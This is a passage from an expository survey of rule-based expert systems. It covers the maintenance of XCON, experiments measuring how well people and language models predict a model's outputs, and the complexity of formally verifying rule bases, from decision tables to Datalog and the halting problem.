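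The rule applies to every computer that is not on its list of VAX models, including models that Digital had yet to design. For each new model, someone would have to decide whether to add it to this list and to any similar list in the other rules. If nobody did, the rule would apply to the new machine by default.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, describe XCON's maintenance as a "nightmare". They say that the people who write large rule bases usually do not specify what function each rule performs, which makes the rules hard to understand and modify. In the disk rule, one condition requires that no drives with closer controllers are still waiting. A comment beside it explains that those drives should go first in case there isn't enough room for all of them. A maintainer who wants to change the condition needs this explanation,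 even though the engine does not.

Few other rule-based systems have a maintenance record as long as XCON's. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) describe their own system, which turned astronomers' proposals into detailed observing parameters, as one of very few that had ever entered operation. XCON is valuable evidence of what happens to a rule base over many years, but it is only one system, and the products in its field changed unusually fast.

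### What RIME was meant to change

Digital responded by developing a new rule-based language called RIME and began writing XCON's successor in it. Bachant (1988), in *RIME*, describes the language as a programming methodology that helps engineers design and develop an expert system. She also hoped it would lead to a tool that could collect knowledge from specialists automatically. To design such a tool, the team first needed a better account of what XCON was doing. XCON ran every day and performed well, so people understood its task at one level, but Bachant judged this understanding incomplete.

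Anyone on the team could read XCON's rules. The maintainers knew which configurations the program should produce, and they could repair individual rules when it produced something else. But they still lacked a general description of the steps the rules followed to reach a configuration, and of each rule's purpose in those steps.

Wright and colleagues, who cite Bachant's work, report that Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. RIME therefore divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize in part of the product range. This helps only if the modules do not depend on each other in too many ways. If the disk rule and the rules for the IDC bus belonged to different people, each would still need to know which facts the other's rules used.

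Soloway and colleagues evaluated how much easier the new version could be to maintain. Their paper appeared while Digital was still writing the new version, so they could assess only RIME's potential, not how the finished system fared over several years of changes.

### A system that worked anyway

XCON's performance is the best evidence against overstating these difficulties. Middlesex University reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The University of Auckland notes give Digital's own figure of around $40 million a year. Soloway and colleagues describe XCON as increasingly difficult to change, but they still call its performance satisfactory.

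The figures are not precise. An accuracy of 95 to 98 percent across 80,000 orders would mean between 1,600 and 4,000 orders with errors. The savings are estimates of what Digital would otherwise have lost through mistakes, and XCON had cost many millions of dollars to develop, according to the notes. Still, Digital used the program every day and thought it worth rewriting, which strongly suggests it was not a failure.

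So a company can benefit from a rule base that nobody fully understands. It helped that people could find and correct XCON's errors. A missing cable might delay an installation, but someone would notice when they tried to connect the machine. If the NASA program had approved a faulty side in orbit, the astronaut might have discovered the error only by trying to fly with it.

Half the rules changed each year, so the maintainers also had to re-establish XCON's accuracy with every new version, and this kept getting harder. Middlesex University notes that the system eventually needed expensive rewriting to restore its operation.

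### Size and structure

Rushby and Crow lost track of the NASA prototype because a few recovery rules depended on the order of 12 tests, and because the test rules recorded nothing when a side passed. The program's size cannot explain the difficulty. Most of its rules formed a table, and a table with twice as many entries would have taken longer to read but would not have been much harder to understand. The same procedure would have been easier to follow with one fact for each stage, even if it had needed more rules.

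Size and structure were both part of the problem in XCON. Ten thousand rules are too many for one person to know well, however neatly they are arranged, but the dependencies between rules determined how many a maintainer had to consider for each change. Jacob and Froscher (1990) start from these dependencies in *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems*. They divide the rules into groups automatically and direct the maintainer's attention to the facts that carry information between groups. A maintainer can then change a fact that stays within one group without studying the rest of the rule base.

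This would have helped in the NASA program by drawing attention to "failure", the fact that the test rules write and the recovery rules read. It might not have been enough, because a list of shared facts does not show which rule fires first. Yen and colleagues address that problem by having developers state the choice explicitly. In their system, a rule names an operation, such as displaying a car's status, and separate methods describe how to carry it out. The developer also specifies how the engine should choose when several methods apply. For the car, it should use all of them, so that a warning about low tire pressure does not hide one about the brakes. They demonstrate the approach on a simple example, not on a system of XCON's size.

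AT&T's configurator is a better test, because some of the products it handled changed almost as fast as Digital's. Wright and colleagues describe a knowledge base that consists mainly of statements about what makes a configuration valid. For example, two types of circuit pack share seven slots on one kind of shelf, so the shelf can hold at most seven of these packs in total. This limit holds whatever order the program processes the packs in. The software also reports contradictions between statements, often before anyone runs the program on an order. Product experts with little training in the language could understand and correct the statements.

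To keep this reasoning fast enough, the designers of the language left out general ways to say "or" and "not". XCON's disk rule, which has five conditions about things that must be absent, would therefore have had to be written differently. Wright and colleagues report that these limits caused no major problems with AT&T's products, and they credit the language with helping them respond quickly to changes. They were describing their own system and did not try it on Digital's computers. But their experience suggests that a knowledge base can stay manageable despite rapid change if the people writing it can express what they know without depending on the order in which a program uses it.

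## How well do people predict a model's output in experiments?

Rushby and Crow were two specialists studying one program. Experiments with hundreds of participants can measure how often people mispredict a system's output and what makes prediction harder, but the systems have to be small enough for a volunteer to work through in one sitting. Researchers in this field call the system a model, whether it is a few if-then rules or a neural network.

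### Two tests

A model is *simulatable* if a person can step through its calculations and reach its output in a reasonable time. Researchers usually test this in two ways. In *forward simulation*, participants get an input and predict the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and its output, then predict the output after a change to the input. For the benefits office, participants in a forward test might predict what the office decides about a childless student with no income. In a counterfactual test, they would be told that decision and predict what the office would decide if the same student had a child.

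*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the second test in symbols. A model M gives the answer y = M(x) to an input x. The predictor sees x, y and a changed input x′, and has to predict M(x′). To find out whether an explanation of y helps, the experimenter asks for the prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes similar before-and-after tests with human participants. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The experimenters also tried to stop participants from succeeding just by giving the true answer, because someone who can tell that a film review is positive will usually agree with a good classifier without knowing how it works.

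Some experimenters give participants the model itself, so forward simulation amounts to emulating it by hand. Others show only examples or explanations, so participants have to predict the output without working through the model's steps. Both types of experiment produce a percentage of correct predictions, but a result from one type is weak evidence about the other.

### Running a small model by hand

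In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people recruited online to run three small models by hand. One was a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no comparisons. Another was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a stored weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is high enough. The third was a neural network, which repeats calculations of this kind in several stages. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for every step, so they needed only arithmetic.

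Next, the experimenters changed one of the input numbers slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for a fresh run. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had fully tried:

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
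| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The experimenters balanced the yes and no answers, so guessing would get half of the single questions right. If everyone either worked out the correct answer or guessed, only about 54 percent worked out the tree's output on the original input, 27 percent the regression's and 20 percent the network's. On the changed input, people did not do statistically better than guessing for the network.

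These figures are low given that participants had every step in front of them. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the regression and network tasks, so the errors probably include both misunderstandings and arithmetic mistakes. Participants also spent much less time on the changed input than on the original one, which suggests that they tried to reason from their earlier run instead of repeating it. This worked about as well as a full run for the tree and the regression, but not for the network.

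The experimenters also counted the operations that each model performs on an input. In one of their trees, an answer five levels down takes 17 operations and an answer ten levels down takes 32. The more operations a model performed, the longer participants took, and some took over half an hour on a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for trees. Regressions and networks each covered a narrower range of sizes, which may have hidden the effect.

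Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggested that people struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. They tested no decision trees or regressions of that size, so they could not tell whether the size or the type of model caused the failures. Even the early version of XCON fired more than a thousand rules for an average order, and each firing involves several operations.

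### Reading a small set of rules

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how people cope with rules. They gave participants *decision sets*, which are collections of independent if-then rules, and told them that the rules described what various aliens liked to eat or which medicines the aliens needed. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to use the rules. They had to give a recommendation that fitted the rules, judge whether a given recommendation did, or judge whether that would change if one fact about the alien changed.

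The rule sets had up to ten lines, and some sets defined new concepts. An earlier version of the research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), gives an example in which "checking the news" or "coughing" means that it is "windy". Another rule can then use "windy" as a condition, which makes a short chain like those in MYCIN.

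Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each new concept added about six. Going from two lines to ten added roughly ten seconds, and going from one concept to five added more than twenty. Repeating the same facts in several rules made little difference. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the full condition each time than when they used named concepts, although Lage and colleagues had expected the names to help. A name shortens the text of a rule, but the reader has to look up the definition and remember the result.

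People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and got fewer of the counterfactual questions right. Neither the length of the rule set nor the number of concepts had a clear effect on accuracy. The experimenters asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so people may have dealt with harder rules by taking more time.

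The sample also favored people who were good at such tasks. Of 900 recruits, 367 remained in the analysis, mainly because the others made mistakes on the practice questions. The rules were easier than those of most expert systems, since they did not depend on firing order and no rule deleted a fact.

In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017), 66 students from a machine learning class used five kinds of rule model to predict whether people would default on credit card payments. They were least accurate with the model whose rules formed an ordered chain of "else-if" statements. It had about 15 conditions on average, and three of the other four models had more, so its length is unlikely to be the reason. Wang suggests that the order made it harder to understand. The two longest models, with about 23 and 35 conditions, took students more than twice as long to use as the shortest, which had 10.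 Wang had designed the shortest model, and the models differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

People do much better when asked about one condition in a small rule. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants saw short rules for judging loans and detecting fraud, and 92 to 100 percent of their responses correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction. This task is like judging whether being a student counts against an applicant, which is easier than predicting the office's decision.

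### Guessing the rule from the results

Most people who deal with an algorithm never see its rules. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, with 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms that rank posts on a social media feed. Each participant saw political posts that one algorithm had ranked very high or very low, but did not see its code or a description of how it worked. Participants then practiced predicting which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. Finally, they made predictions for new pairs without feedback. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

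Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm's output accurately only if the concept behind it was *available* (it comes readily to mind), *compact* (people can treat it as a single idea) and *aligned* (the algorithm applies it as the participant would). Accuracy averaged 85 percent for the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54 percent for the other 20. The lowest figure in the first group was 79.6 percent, and the highest in the second was 61.6 percent.

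The complexity of the calculation did not determine the result:

| How the algorithm ranks posts | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| By a simple count or date | Most likes; newest first | Most first-person pronouns; most commas relative to other punctuation |
| By a large trained model's rating | Severe toxicity; writing quality | Relevance to winter; mentions of time |

One algorithm counted first-person pronouns. A person who knew this could predict its rankings almost perfectly by counting them, but participants did badly because it didn't occur to them to look at pronouns. The language model GPT-4o rated writing quality. Nobody could follow its calculations by hand, but people's own ideas of good writing mostly agreed with its ratings. So the experiment mainly tested whether people could find the right concept, not whether they could follow the algorithm's steps.

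Participants who had the right concept rarely had trouble applying it. Those whose description of the algorithm matched it completely got 97.5 percent of their predictions right. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched completely or closely, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five algorithms that met the criteria. Many of the others suspected that the algorithm used likes, replies or views, even when it did not use them.

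The evidence for the three criteria has some limits. Popowski and colleagues classified the algorithms themselves, and only five met the criteria. Five of the other 20 had random noise in their rankings, which nobody could have predicted in full. But most participants also failed to predict simple algorithms without noise, such as the pronoun count, so noise cannot explain the whole gap between the two groups.

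### Right predictions from a wrong theory

Some participants in that experiment predicted well for the wrong reasons. One ranked the post with fewer words higher and was right 87 percent of the time, although the algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Two people with the pronoun algorithm were nearly perfect because they ranked posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower. Eight percent of participants got at least 80 percent right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm.

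*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in an experiment on explanations. It showed 200 people irregular curves, which a simulated AI sorted into Class A or Class B. Class A curves contained a peak and Class B curves contained a valley, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. As the explanation, a colored overlay highlighted the part of the curve that the AI had used. The overlay did not show whether a peak or a valley had determined the class, so participants had to learn this from 20 practice curves with feedback. They then predicted the class of 20 more curves without feedback.

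For some groups, the experimenters shifted the overlay so that only part of it covered the right region. Average accuracy was 69 percent when the overlay was fully correct, 62.5 percent when 85 percent of it was in the right place, 54.4 percent when 70 percent was, and 52.5 percent when 55 percent was. It is unclear from the data whether the smallest shift reduced accuracy, but the larger ones left most people close to guessing.

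Even with the correct overlay, only 23 of 51 participants got at least 80 percent of their predictions right. When the experimenters asked these 23 what pattern the AI used, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, which is hard with abstract curves. Others may have learned a habit that worked on these curves without understanding the rule. Baer and colleagues point out that one written question is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

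People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the two groups with the least accurate overlays, 40 and 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although average accuracy in both groups was close to guessing.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model as the participant. The language model reads an explanation of another model and predicts that model's outputs, and the explanation scores well if the predictions are right. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) that the language model can get high scores without using the explanation.

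Researchers tested how well four language models could predict the outputs of text classifiers, which do things like infer a person's occupation from a biography or the emotion in a comment. The language models were given only a description of the task and the possible answers, with no examples or explanations of the classifier's behavior, and they matched more than 70 percent of its outputs on several datasets. The researchers had chosen test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Always giving the true answer would therefore have scored 50 percent, so a language model that scored 70 percent also reproduced at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts misled both models.

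For three of the four language models, explanations raised the scores only slightly. In one comparison, the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method explained "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another with irrelevant words such as "scholarship" and "professor", but the language model's average score was 71.2 percent with both. This shows that a high score can come from solving the task directly, although, as Poché and colleagues note, it does not prove that the language models ignored the explanations.

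Hiding the answers behind labels such as "Class 1" prevents this, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which label stands for which answer. The researchers built an explanation that did only this, and it beat all the explanation methods they compared it with. They recommend including such an explanation in every test as a check, and using more cases in which the classifier is wrong.

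The result can also depend on which language model makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a counterfactual test in which five language models of different strengths made the predictions. The explanations came from the model under study, before and after its developers trained it to explain itself. The explanations from before training didn't help any of the five predictors. Those from after training helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific statements about what would change the output that were often wrong. An experimenter who had used only a weak predictor would have concluded that the training worked.

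### Typical and arbitrary inputs

A high score in any of these experiments shows that the person predicts well on inputs like those in the test, but not that they could predict the output for every input the system accepts, however unusual.

One reason is that average accuracy can hide errors on rare cases. Suppose 2 percent of the students who apply to the benefits office have a dependent child, and the order in which the engine fires its rules exempts them from refusal. A clerk who thinks the office refuses every student will be right about 98 percent of them and wrong about every student with a child. If the clerk is tested on 20 randomly chosen students, there is about a two-in-three chance that none has a child and the clerk gets a perfect score. If the office later opened a branch beside a college nursery and more students with children applied, the clerk's accuracy would drop even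 though nobody had changed the rules.

Another reason is that features which usually occur together sometimes occur separately. In the feed experiment, ranking by replies and ranking by likes gave the same order for every pair of posts that Popowski and colleagues compared, so someone who wrongly thought the feed ranked posts by replies could score 100 percent. But a post that annoys people may get hundreds of replies and very few likes, and the two theories would then give opposite predictions. Counterfactual questions often create such cases, because they change one feature and leave the others unchanged. Someone who tried to push a post up the feed by collecting replies would also soon discover the mistake.

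The choice of posts also matters for the large trained models. Each test pair combined a post the algorithm ranked very high with one it ranked very low, so participants mostly had to tell clearly toxic posts from harmless ones. Their judgments could match the algorithm's rankings on such pairs but differ on posts with sarcasm, quotations or reclaimed slurs. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a person who writes about past self-harm to find others in recovery. That person needs to know exactly where the algorithm draws the line between appropriate and inappropriate posts, while a casual reader needs only a rough idea.

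Rarity also doesn't protect the system when someone chooses the input deliberately. An applicant who wants to get around the benefits rules, or an engineer who wants to find faults in them, will look for the unusual combinations that a random test is likely to miss.

To tell a correct theory from one that only fits the usual cases, an experimenter needs inputs for which the two predict different outputs. Such inputs are easy to find for an algorithm that ranks posts by likes, because the experimenter knows the rule and can pick a post with many replies and few likes. When thousands of rules interact, perhaps nobody knows where a plausible theory goes wrong, and people can't deliberately choose test cases for an exception they haven't thought of.

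## When can a static rule base be checked in practical time?

A computer can find exceptions that nobody has thought of, provided it has time to try every combination of inputs. For yes-or-no inputs, this is easy to program but soon becomes too slow as inputs are added. At a million cases a second, 20 inputs take about one second, 40 take about 13 days and 60 take about 36,500 years. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more inputs in the same time.

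A practical check therefore has to settle most cases without running them, and whether it can depends on what the rules contain. Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable*, meaning solvable in practical time as the system grows, if it can be solved in *polynomial* time. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². Trying every combination of n yes-or-no inputs takes *exponential* time, because each new input doubles the number of combinations.

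### Decision trees

Decision trees are the easiest to check. Every input follows a single path through the tree's questions to one decision, called a leaf, so a program can check a property by examining each leaf and the answers that lead to it.

If the benefits office used a tree, a program could check that the tree never refuses anyone who is not a student. The program would find every leaf marked "refused" and check that the path to it includes the answer "yes" to "Student?". If a path lacked that answer, the office could wrongly refuse someone. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 of these checks, even if it asks about 60 different facts.

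But some knowledge does not fit into a small tree. For example, a rule might approve a form if an odd number of its 20 boxes are ticked. Changing any one box changes the result, so every path must test all 20, and the tree has 2²⁰ leaves, or just over a million. Converting a rule base into a tree to avoid a slow check can therefore produce an enormous tree.

### Rules that only need facts to be present

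Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, in *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, give the example of a steam engine with three warning signals. In words, its rules are:

- If signal 1 is on, a valve is closed.
- If signal 2 is on, the engine is losing pressure.
- If a valve is closed and the engine is losing pressure, there is a leak.
- If signal 3 is on, the engine is overheating.
- If there is a leak, shut the engine down.
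- If the engine is overheating, shut it down.

The reasoning here is monotonic, so an extra signal can't remove a conclusion. One run with all three signals on therefore produces every conclusion the rules can reach from any input. Dantsin and colleagues note that such a run can finish in time proportional to the size of the rule base, so a rule base with 60 inputs needs one quick run instead of 2⁶⁰.

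A similar run shows whether the engine can ever shut down without signal 3. The checker turns that signal off and every other signal on. Signals 1 and 2 then lead to a leak and a shutdown, so it can. A run with every signal off produces only the conclusions that hold for every input, and this example has none.

This shortcut fails if a rule requires a fact to be absent. Suppose the benefits office's engine always fires R3, which exempts people with children, before R2, which refuses students who are not exempt. A run that includes a low income, student status and a dependent child gives only "eligible". A checker that relied on this run would report that the office never refuses anyone, although the office refuses every childless student.

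Inputs that exclude each other cause the opposite error. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, give the example of a rule for people who are both undergraduates and graduate students. Nobody can be both, so the rule can never fire, but it does fire in a run with every fact present. A checker can handle one such pair with two runs, leaving out a different fact each time. With 30 pairs, it would need a separate run for every way of choosing one fact from each pair, which makes 2³⁰ runs, or more than a billion.

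Exclusive inputs can also replace "not". If "student" and "not a student" are separate inputs and every applicant has exactly one of them, a rule can test for the absence of the first by requiring the second. The rules then have no explicit negative conditions but can be as hard to check as rules that have them.

### Decision tables

In a decision table, each row is a rule and each column is an input. Each cell gives the value the rule requires, or a dash if the value doesn't matter. Two rows overlap if some case satisfies both, which is true unless they require different values in at least one column. A program can find every overlap by comparing each pair of rows, and n rows make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. XCON had 6,200 rules in 1987. A table with that many rows has 19,216,900 pairs, which take about 19 seconds to check at a million comparisons a second.

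Missing cases are harder to find than overlaps. A case is missing only if every row fails to match it, so comparing two rows at a time cannot reveal it. Preece and colleagues describe the Rule Checker Program, from 1982, which looked for missing cases by going through every combination of values. It worked for ONCOCIN, a cancer treatment adviser developed at Stanford, because ONCOCIN's developers had divided the rules into separate contexts, each with its own small table.

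The same method would not work for one of the rule bases that Preece and colleagues discuss. It had 144 rules and 49 items of data with three possible values each, which makes 3⁴⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²³. Checking a million a second would take more than seven billion years. Their tool, COVER, examined only about 11,000. It tried small combinations first, and when one was missing, it skipped the larger ones that contained it. It also combined only items that existing rules connected. This directs the search toward plausible omissions, so finding no missing cases does not prove that there are none.

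Missing cases are easy to find if no two rows overlap. For example, a table might have one row for students, another for people with a low income who are not students, and a third for everyone else. With yes-or-no inputs, the first row covers half of all possible combinations and the other two cover a quarter each. These add up to the whole, so nothing is missing. A program can do this sum for thousands of rows, but the method works only because no combination is counted twice.

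### Chains with negative conditions

Many rule bases chain rules together and include conditions that require a fact to be absent. The simplest are *acyclic*, meaning no conclusion depends on itself, directly or through other rules. The engine can then finish all the rules that might add a fact before it tests whether that fact is absent. The benefits office's rules work this way if R3 always comes before R2. A single run is quick because the engine needs to consider each rule only once.

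Checking a property for all inputs is much harder, and computer scientists classify this problem as *coNP-complete*. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed grid shows that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. In *coNP*, every "no" has such evidence. "Does this property hold for every input?" belongs to coNP because one bad input shows that the property fails, and one run confirms that the input is bad. A problem is coNP-complete if it belongs to coNP and a computer can quickly translate every other coNP problem into it. A method that always solved it in polynomial time would therefore do the same for all the others.

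A small puzzle shows how such a translation works. A committee must include Ann or Bob, must include Carol if it includes Ann, and must not include both Bob and Carol. An author can turn this into four rules:

- If Ann and Bob are both absent, add "broken".
- If Ann is present and Carol is absent, add "broken".
- If Bob and Carol are both present, add "broken".
- If "broken" is not in memory after the other rules have finished, add "success".

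The property "no input leads to 'success'" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. It fails here because Ann and Carol form a valid committee. A puzzle with 300 people and 1,000 requirements, each about three people, would need only 1,001 rules. Anyone could read them, and a computer could test a proposed committee almost instantly. But nobody knows a method guaranteed to check the property quickly for every such puzzle. Finding the gaps in a decision table is equally hard in general, because a missing case must match none of the rows, just as a valid committee must break none of the requirements.

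Whether a fast method exists depends on the P versus NP question, which asks whether computers can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. If they can, the same is true of coNP. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on 28 November that the question was still open and that most computer scientists expected the answer to be no. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson had just written that he felt a proof of this was "not far". Such a proof would mean that no method can check every acyclic rule base in polynomial time. Even if the answer is yes, rule checking might not improve, because Basu and Sabin point out that the resulting method could be too slow to use.

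Rules that delete facts can make even a single run very long. For example, 40 yes-or-no facts can serve as the digits of a binary counter. Rules that add and delete these facts to keep raising the counter by one will fire more than a trillion times before it returns to zero.

### Recursive rules over a database

The rules so far concern one case with a fixed list of facts. Other rules apply to any number of people or things in a database. Datalog, a language for such rules, can define ancestors like this:

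- If X is a parent of Y, then X is an ancestor of Y.
- If X is a parent of Z, and Z is an ancestor of Y, then X is an ancestor of Y.

The second rule is *recursive* because it uses known ancestors to find more. Krötzsch (2016) explains in *Database Theory* that a simple way to run such rules is to replace the variables X, Y and Z with every possible combination of names. With 1,000 people, the second rule has 1,000³, or a billion, combinations. For any given set of rules, the number of combinations grows only as a fixed power of the number of people, so running the rules takes polynomial time in the size of the database.

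The time needed rises much faster if the rules themselves become more complicated. A rule with ten variables has 10³⁰ combinations for the same 1,000 people. Better engines avoid checking many of these, but Dantsin and colleagues show that the problem is among the hardest solvable in exponential time. Some sets of rules must therefore take exponential time on any engine, whether or not P equals NP.

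A checker cannot try every input to a Datalog program, because there is no limit to the size of the database, but some properties are still easy to check. *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable* (Shmueli, 1993) shows that one tiny database is enough to find out whether the rules can ever produce an answer to a given question. The database contains a single name and one fact for every kind of input. For the ancestor rules, it would contain one person who is their own parent. No such family exists, but any chain of rules that works on some real database also works on this one. This is the same shortcut as turning on every signal of the steam engine, and it can likewise fail if a rule contains "not" or if the checker has to rule out people who are their own parents.

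Comparing two versions of a Datalog program is much harder. After simplifying some rules, a maintainer may want to know whether the new version gives the same answers as the old one on every database. Shmueli proved that this problem is *undecidable*, which means no program can answer the question correctly for every pair of versions, however long it runs.

The proof uses grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of symbols. One simple grammar generates "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on. A database can store the string "ab" as two facts, "a leads from 1 to 2" and "b leads from 2 to 3". Two Datalog rules can then recognize the strings that the grammar generates:

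- There is a match from X to Y if a leads from X to U and b leads from U to Y.
- There is a match from X to Y if a leads from X to U, there is a match from U to V, and b leads from V to Y.

Any grammar of this type can be translated into a Datalog program in a similar way. Mathematicians had already proved that no program can always tell whether two such grammars generate the same strings. A program that could compare any two Datalog programs could also tell whether two grammars do, so it cannot exist.

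Shmueli credits the logician Haim Gaifman with observing that it is also undecidable whether an edit as small as removing one condition from one rule changes the answers.

Many properties that people want to check are easier to check than this because they are simpler than the rules. For example, "the office refuses only students" means that for every database, everyone on the list of people the office refuses is also on the list of students. Checking whether one list is always contained in another is called the *containment* problem. It is undecidable if both lists can come from any recursive Datalog rules. But if the rules defining the second list are not recursive, as is the case for many of these properties, a program can always decide containment, at least when no rule contains "not".

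A decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. In the worst case, checking whether a recursive program and a non-recursive one are equivalent takes triply exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^(2ⁿ)). For n = 3, this is about 10⁷⁷.

### Rules that can create facts without limit

The ancestor rules can only relate people who are already in the database, so a run eventually ends. A rule such as "if n is a ticket number, then n + 1 is also a ticket number" creates a new number each time it fires, so a run may never end. With rules that create new values like this, a rule base can simulate any computer program.

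Dantsin and colleagues describe how to do this for a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a cursor that points to one cell, and a list of possible states. Facts in working memory record the machine's state, the cursor's position and the symbol in each cell at each time. A typical rule is that if the machine is in state A at time t and the cursor points to a cell containing 1, then at time t + 1 the machine is in state B, that cell contains 0, and the cursor is one cell to the right. Other rules copy the contents of every other cell to time t + 1. A final rule adds "accept" when the machine reaches a particular state.

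If the machine can take at most 1,000 steps, the author can list every time and cell in advance, so ordinary yes-or-no facts are enough. Without such a limit, the rules must keep creating new times, and it may be impossible to know whether they will ever add "accept". This is a form of the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop.

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

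*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to other properties of what programs compute. No program can always decide whether a given program has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, the benefits office could add rules that simulate some unrelated program, plus a rule that refuses every applicant once that program stops. A program that could always tell whether such an office would refuse a person who is not a student could also solve the halting problem.

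Neither result prevents a proof about a particular rule base. The proof that the benefits office refuses only students still holds if the office adds rules that simulate a computer, as long as none of them writes "refused" or "student". If one of them writes "refused" without requiring "student", the proof fails, but the office may still refuse only students, because that rule might never fire. A checker for such languages can therefore be reliable if it is allowed to answer "don't know".

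Real computers have limited memory, so they can't create facts forever, and a checker could in principle follow a run until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so a run could be too long to follow. A limit on the number of firings is more useful. If the engine always stops after 1,000 firings, the checker has a finite problem again, although it may still be a hard one.

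### Why real rule bases can be easier

These results describe the worst case for each type of rule base. A CLIPS program can simulate a Turing machine, so no checker can handle every CLIPS program. But that doesn't make every CLIPS program hard to check. NASA's backpack program, for example, was written in CLIPS but was mostly a lookup table.

Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, accepts that any method guaranteed to find every potential contradiction is intractable in the worst case, but reports that his own worked on fairly complex real rule bases. His program, KB-Reducer, worked out the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion, so that it could then look for inputs that lead to conflicting conclusions. According to Preece and colleagues, KB-Reducer took ten hours of processor time to check a rule base with 570 rules and generated 35,000 sets of inputs.

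In the worst case, KB-Reducer must generate 3ⁿ sets for n inputs, because a set can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. Ten inputs could give 59,049 sets, more than the program needed for all 570 rules. Ginsberg argues that the worst case will rarely occur, because people don't write enough rules by hand to distinguish between all these combinations.

Chaining can do more than this argument assumes. Suppose there are 20 intermediate facts, each with two rules that can establish it from different inputs, and one final rule that requires all 20 facts. These 41 rules give just over a million (2²⁰) sets of inputs that lead to the final conclusion. Yet all the rules are positive, so one run with every input present would show that the conclusion is reachable. The difficulty of checking a rule base can therefore depend on the method. SAT solvers, which search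 for values that make a logical formula true, can often avoid listing such sets by ruling out many inputs at once.

Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran the verification tool COVER on five real systems, three of them in regular use. Its most thorough check traced every chain of rules. They estimate the number of paths as bᵈ, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of two rules give 9 paths, and chains of ten give 59,049. The chains in the five systems were short, and none of the checks came close to the worst case. The number of rules did not predict how long a check took.

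Preece and Shinghal suspect that short chains are common in practice, but they base this on experience and anecdotes, and they don't consider their five systems a representative sample. MYCIN also has short chains, but COVER could not have checked it properly because COVER doesn't handle certainty factors.

COVER also treats rules as logical statements and assumes the engine behaves as expected. One of the five systems was the NASA backpack program, whose correct operation depended on which of several rules fired first. COVER could find some faults in the program's rules, but it did not check the effect of firing order. Its success therefore shows that tracing chains can be practical, but a program that passes the check may still run incorrectly.

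### Conditions for a practical check

A full check is most likely to be practical if the inputs fall into a finite number of groups that the rules treat alike. Income can have any number of values, but if the rules only test whether it is below 10,000 or below 20,000, a checker needs to consider just three ranges. This division is not enough if the rules also compare income with rent or multiply income by the number of children.

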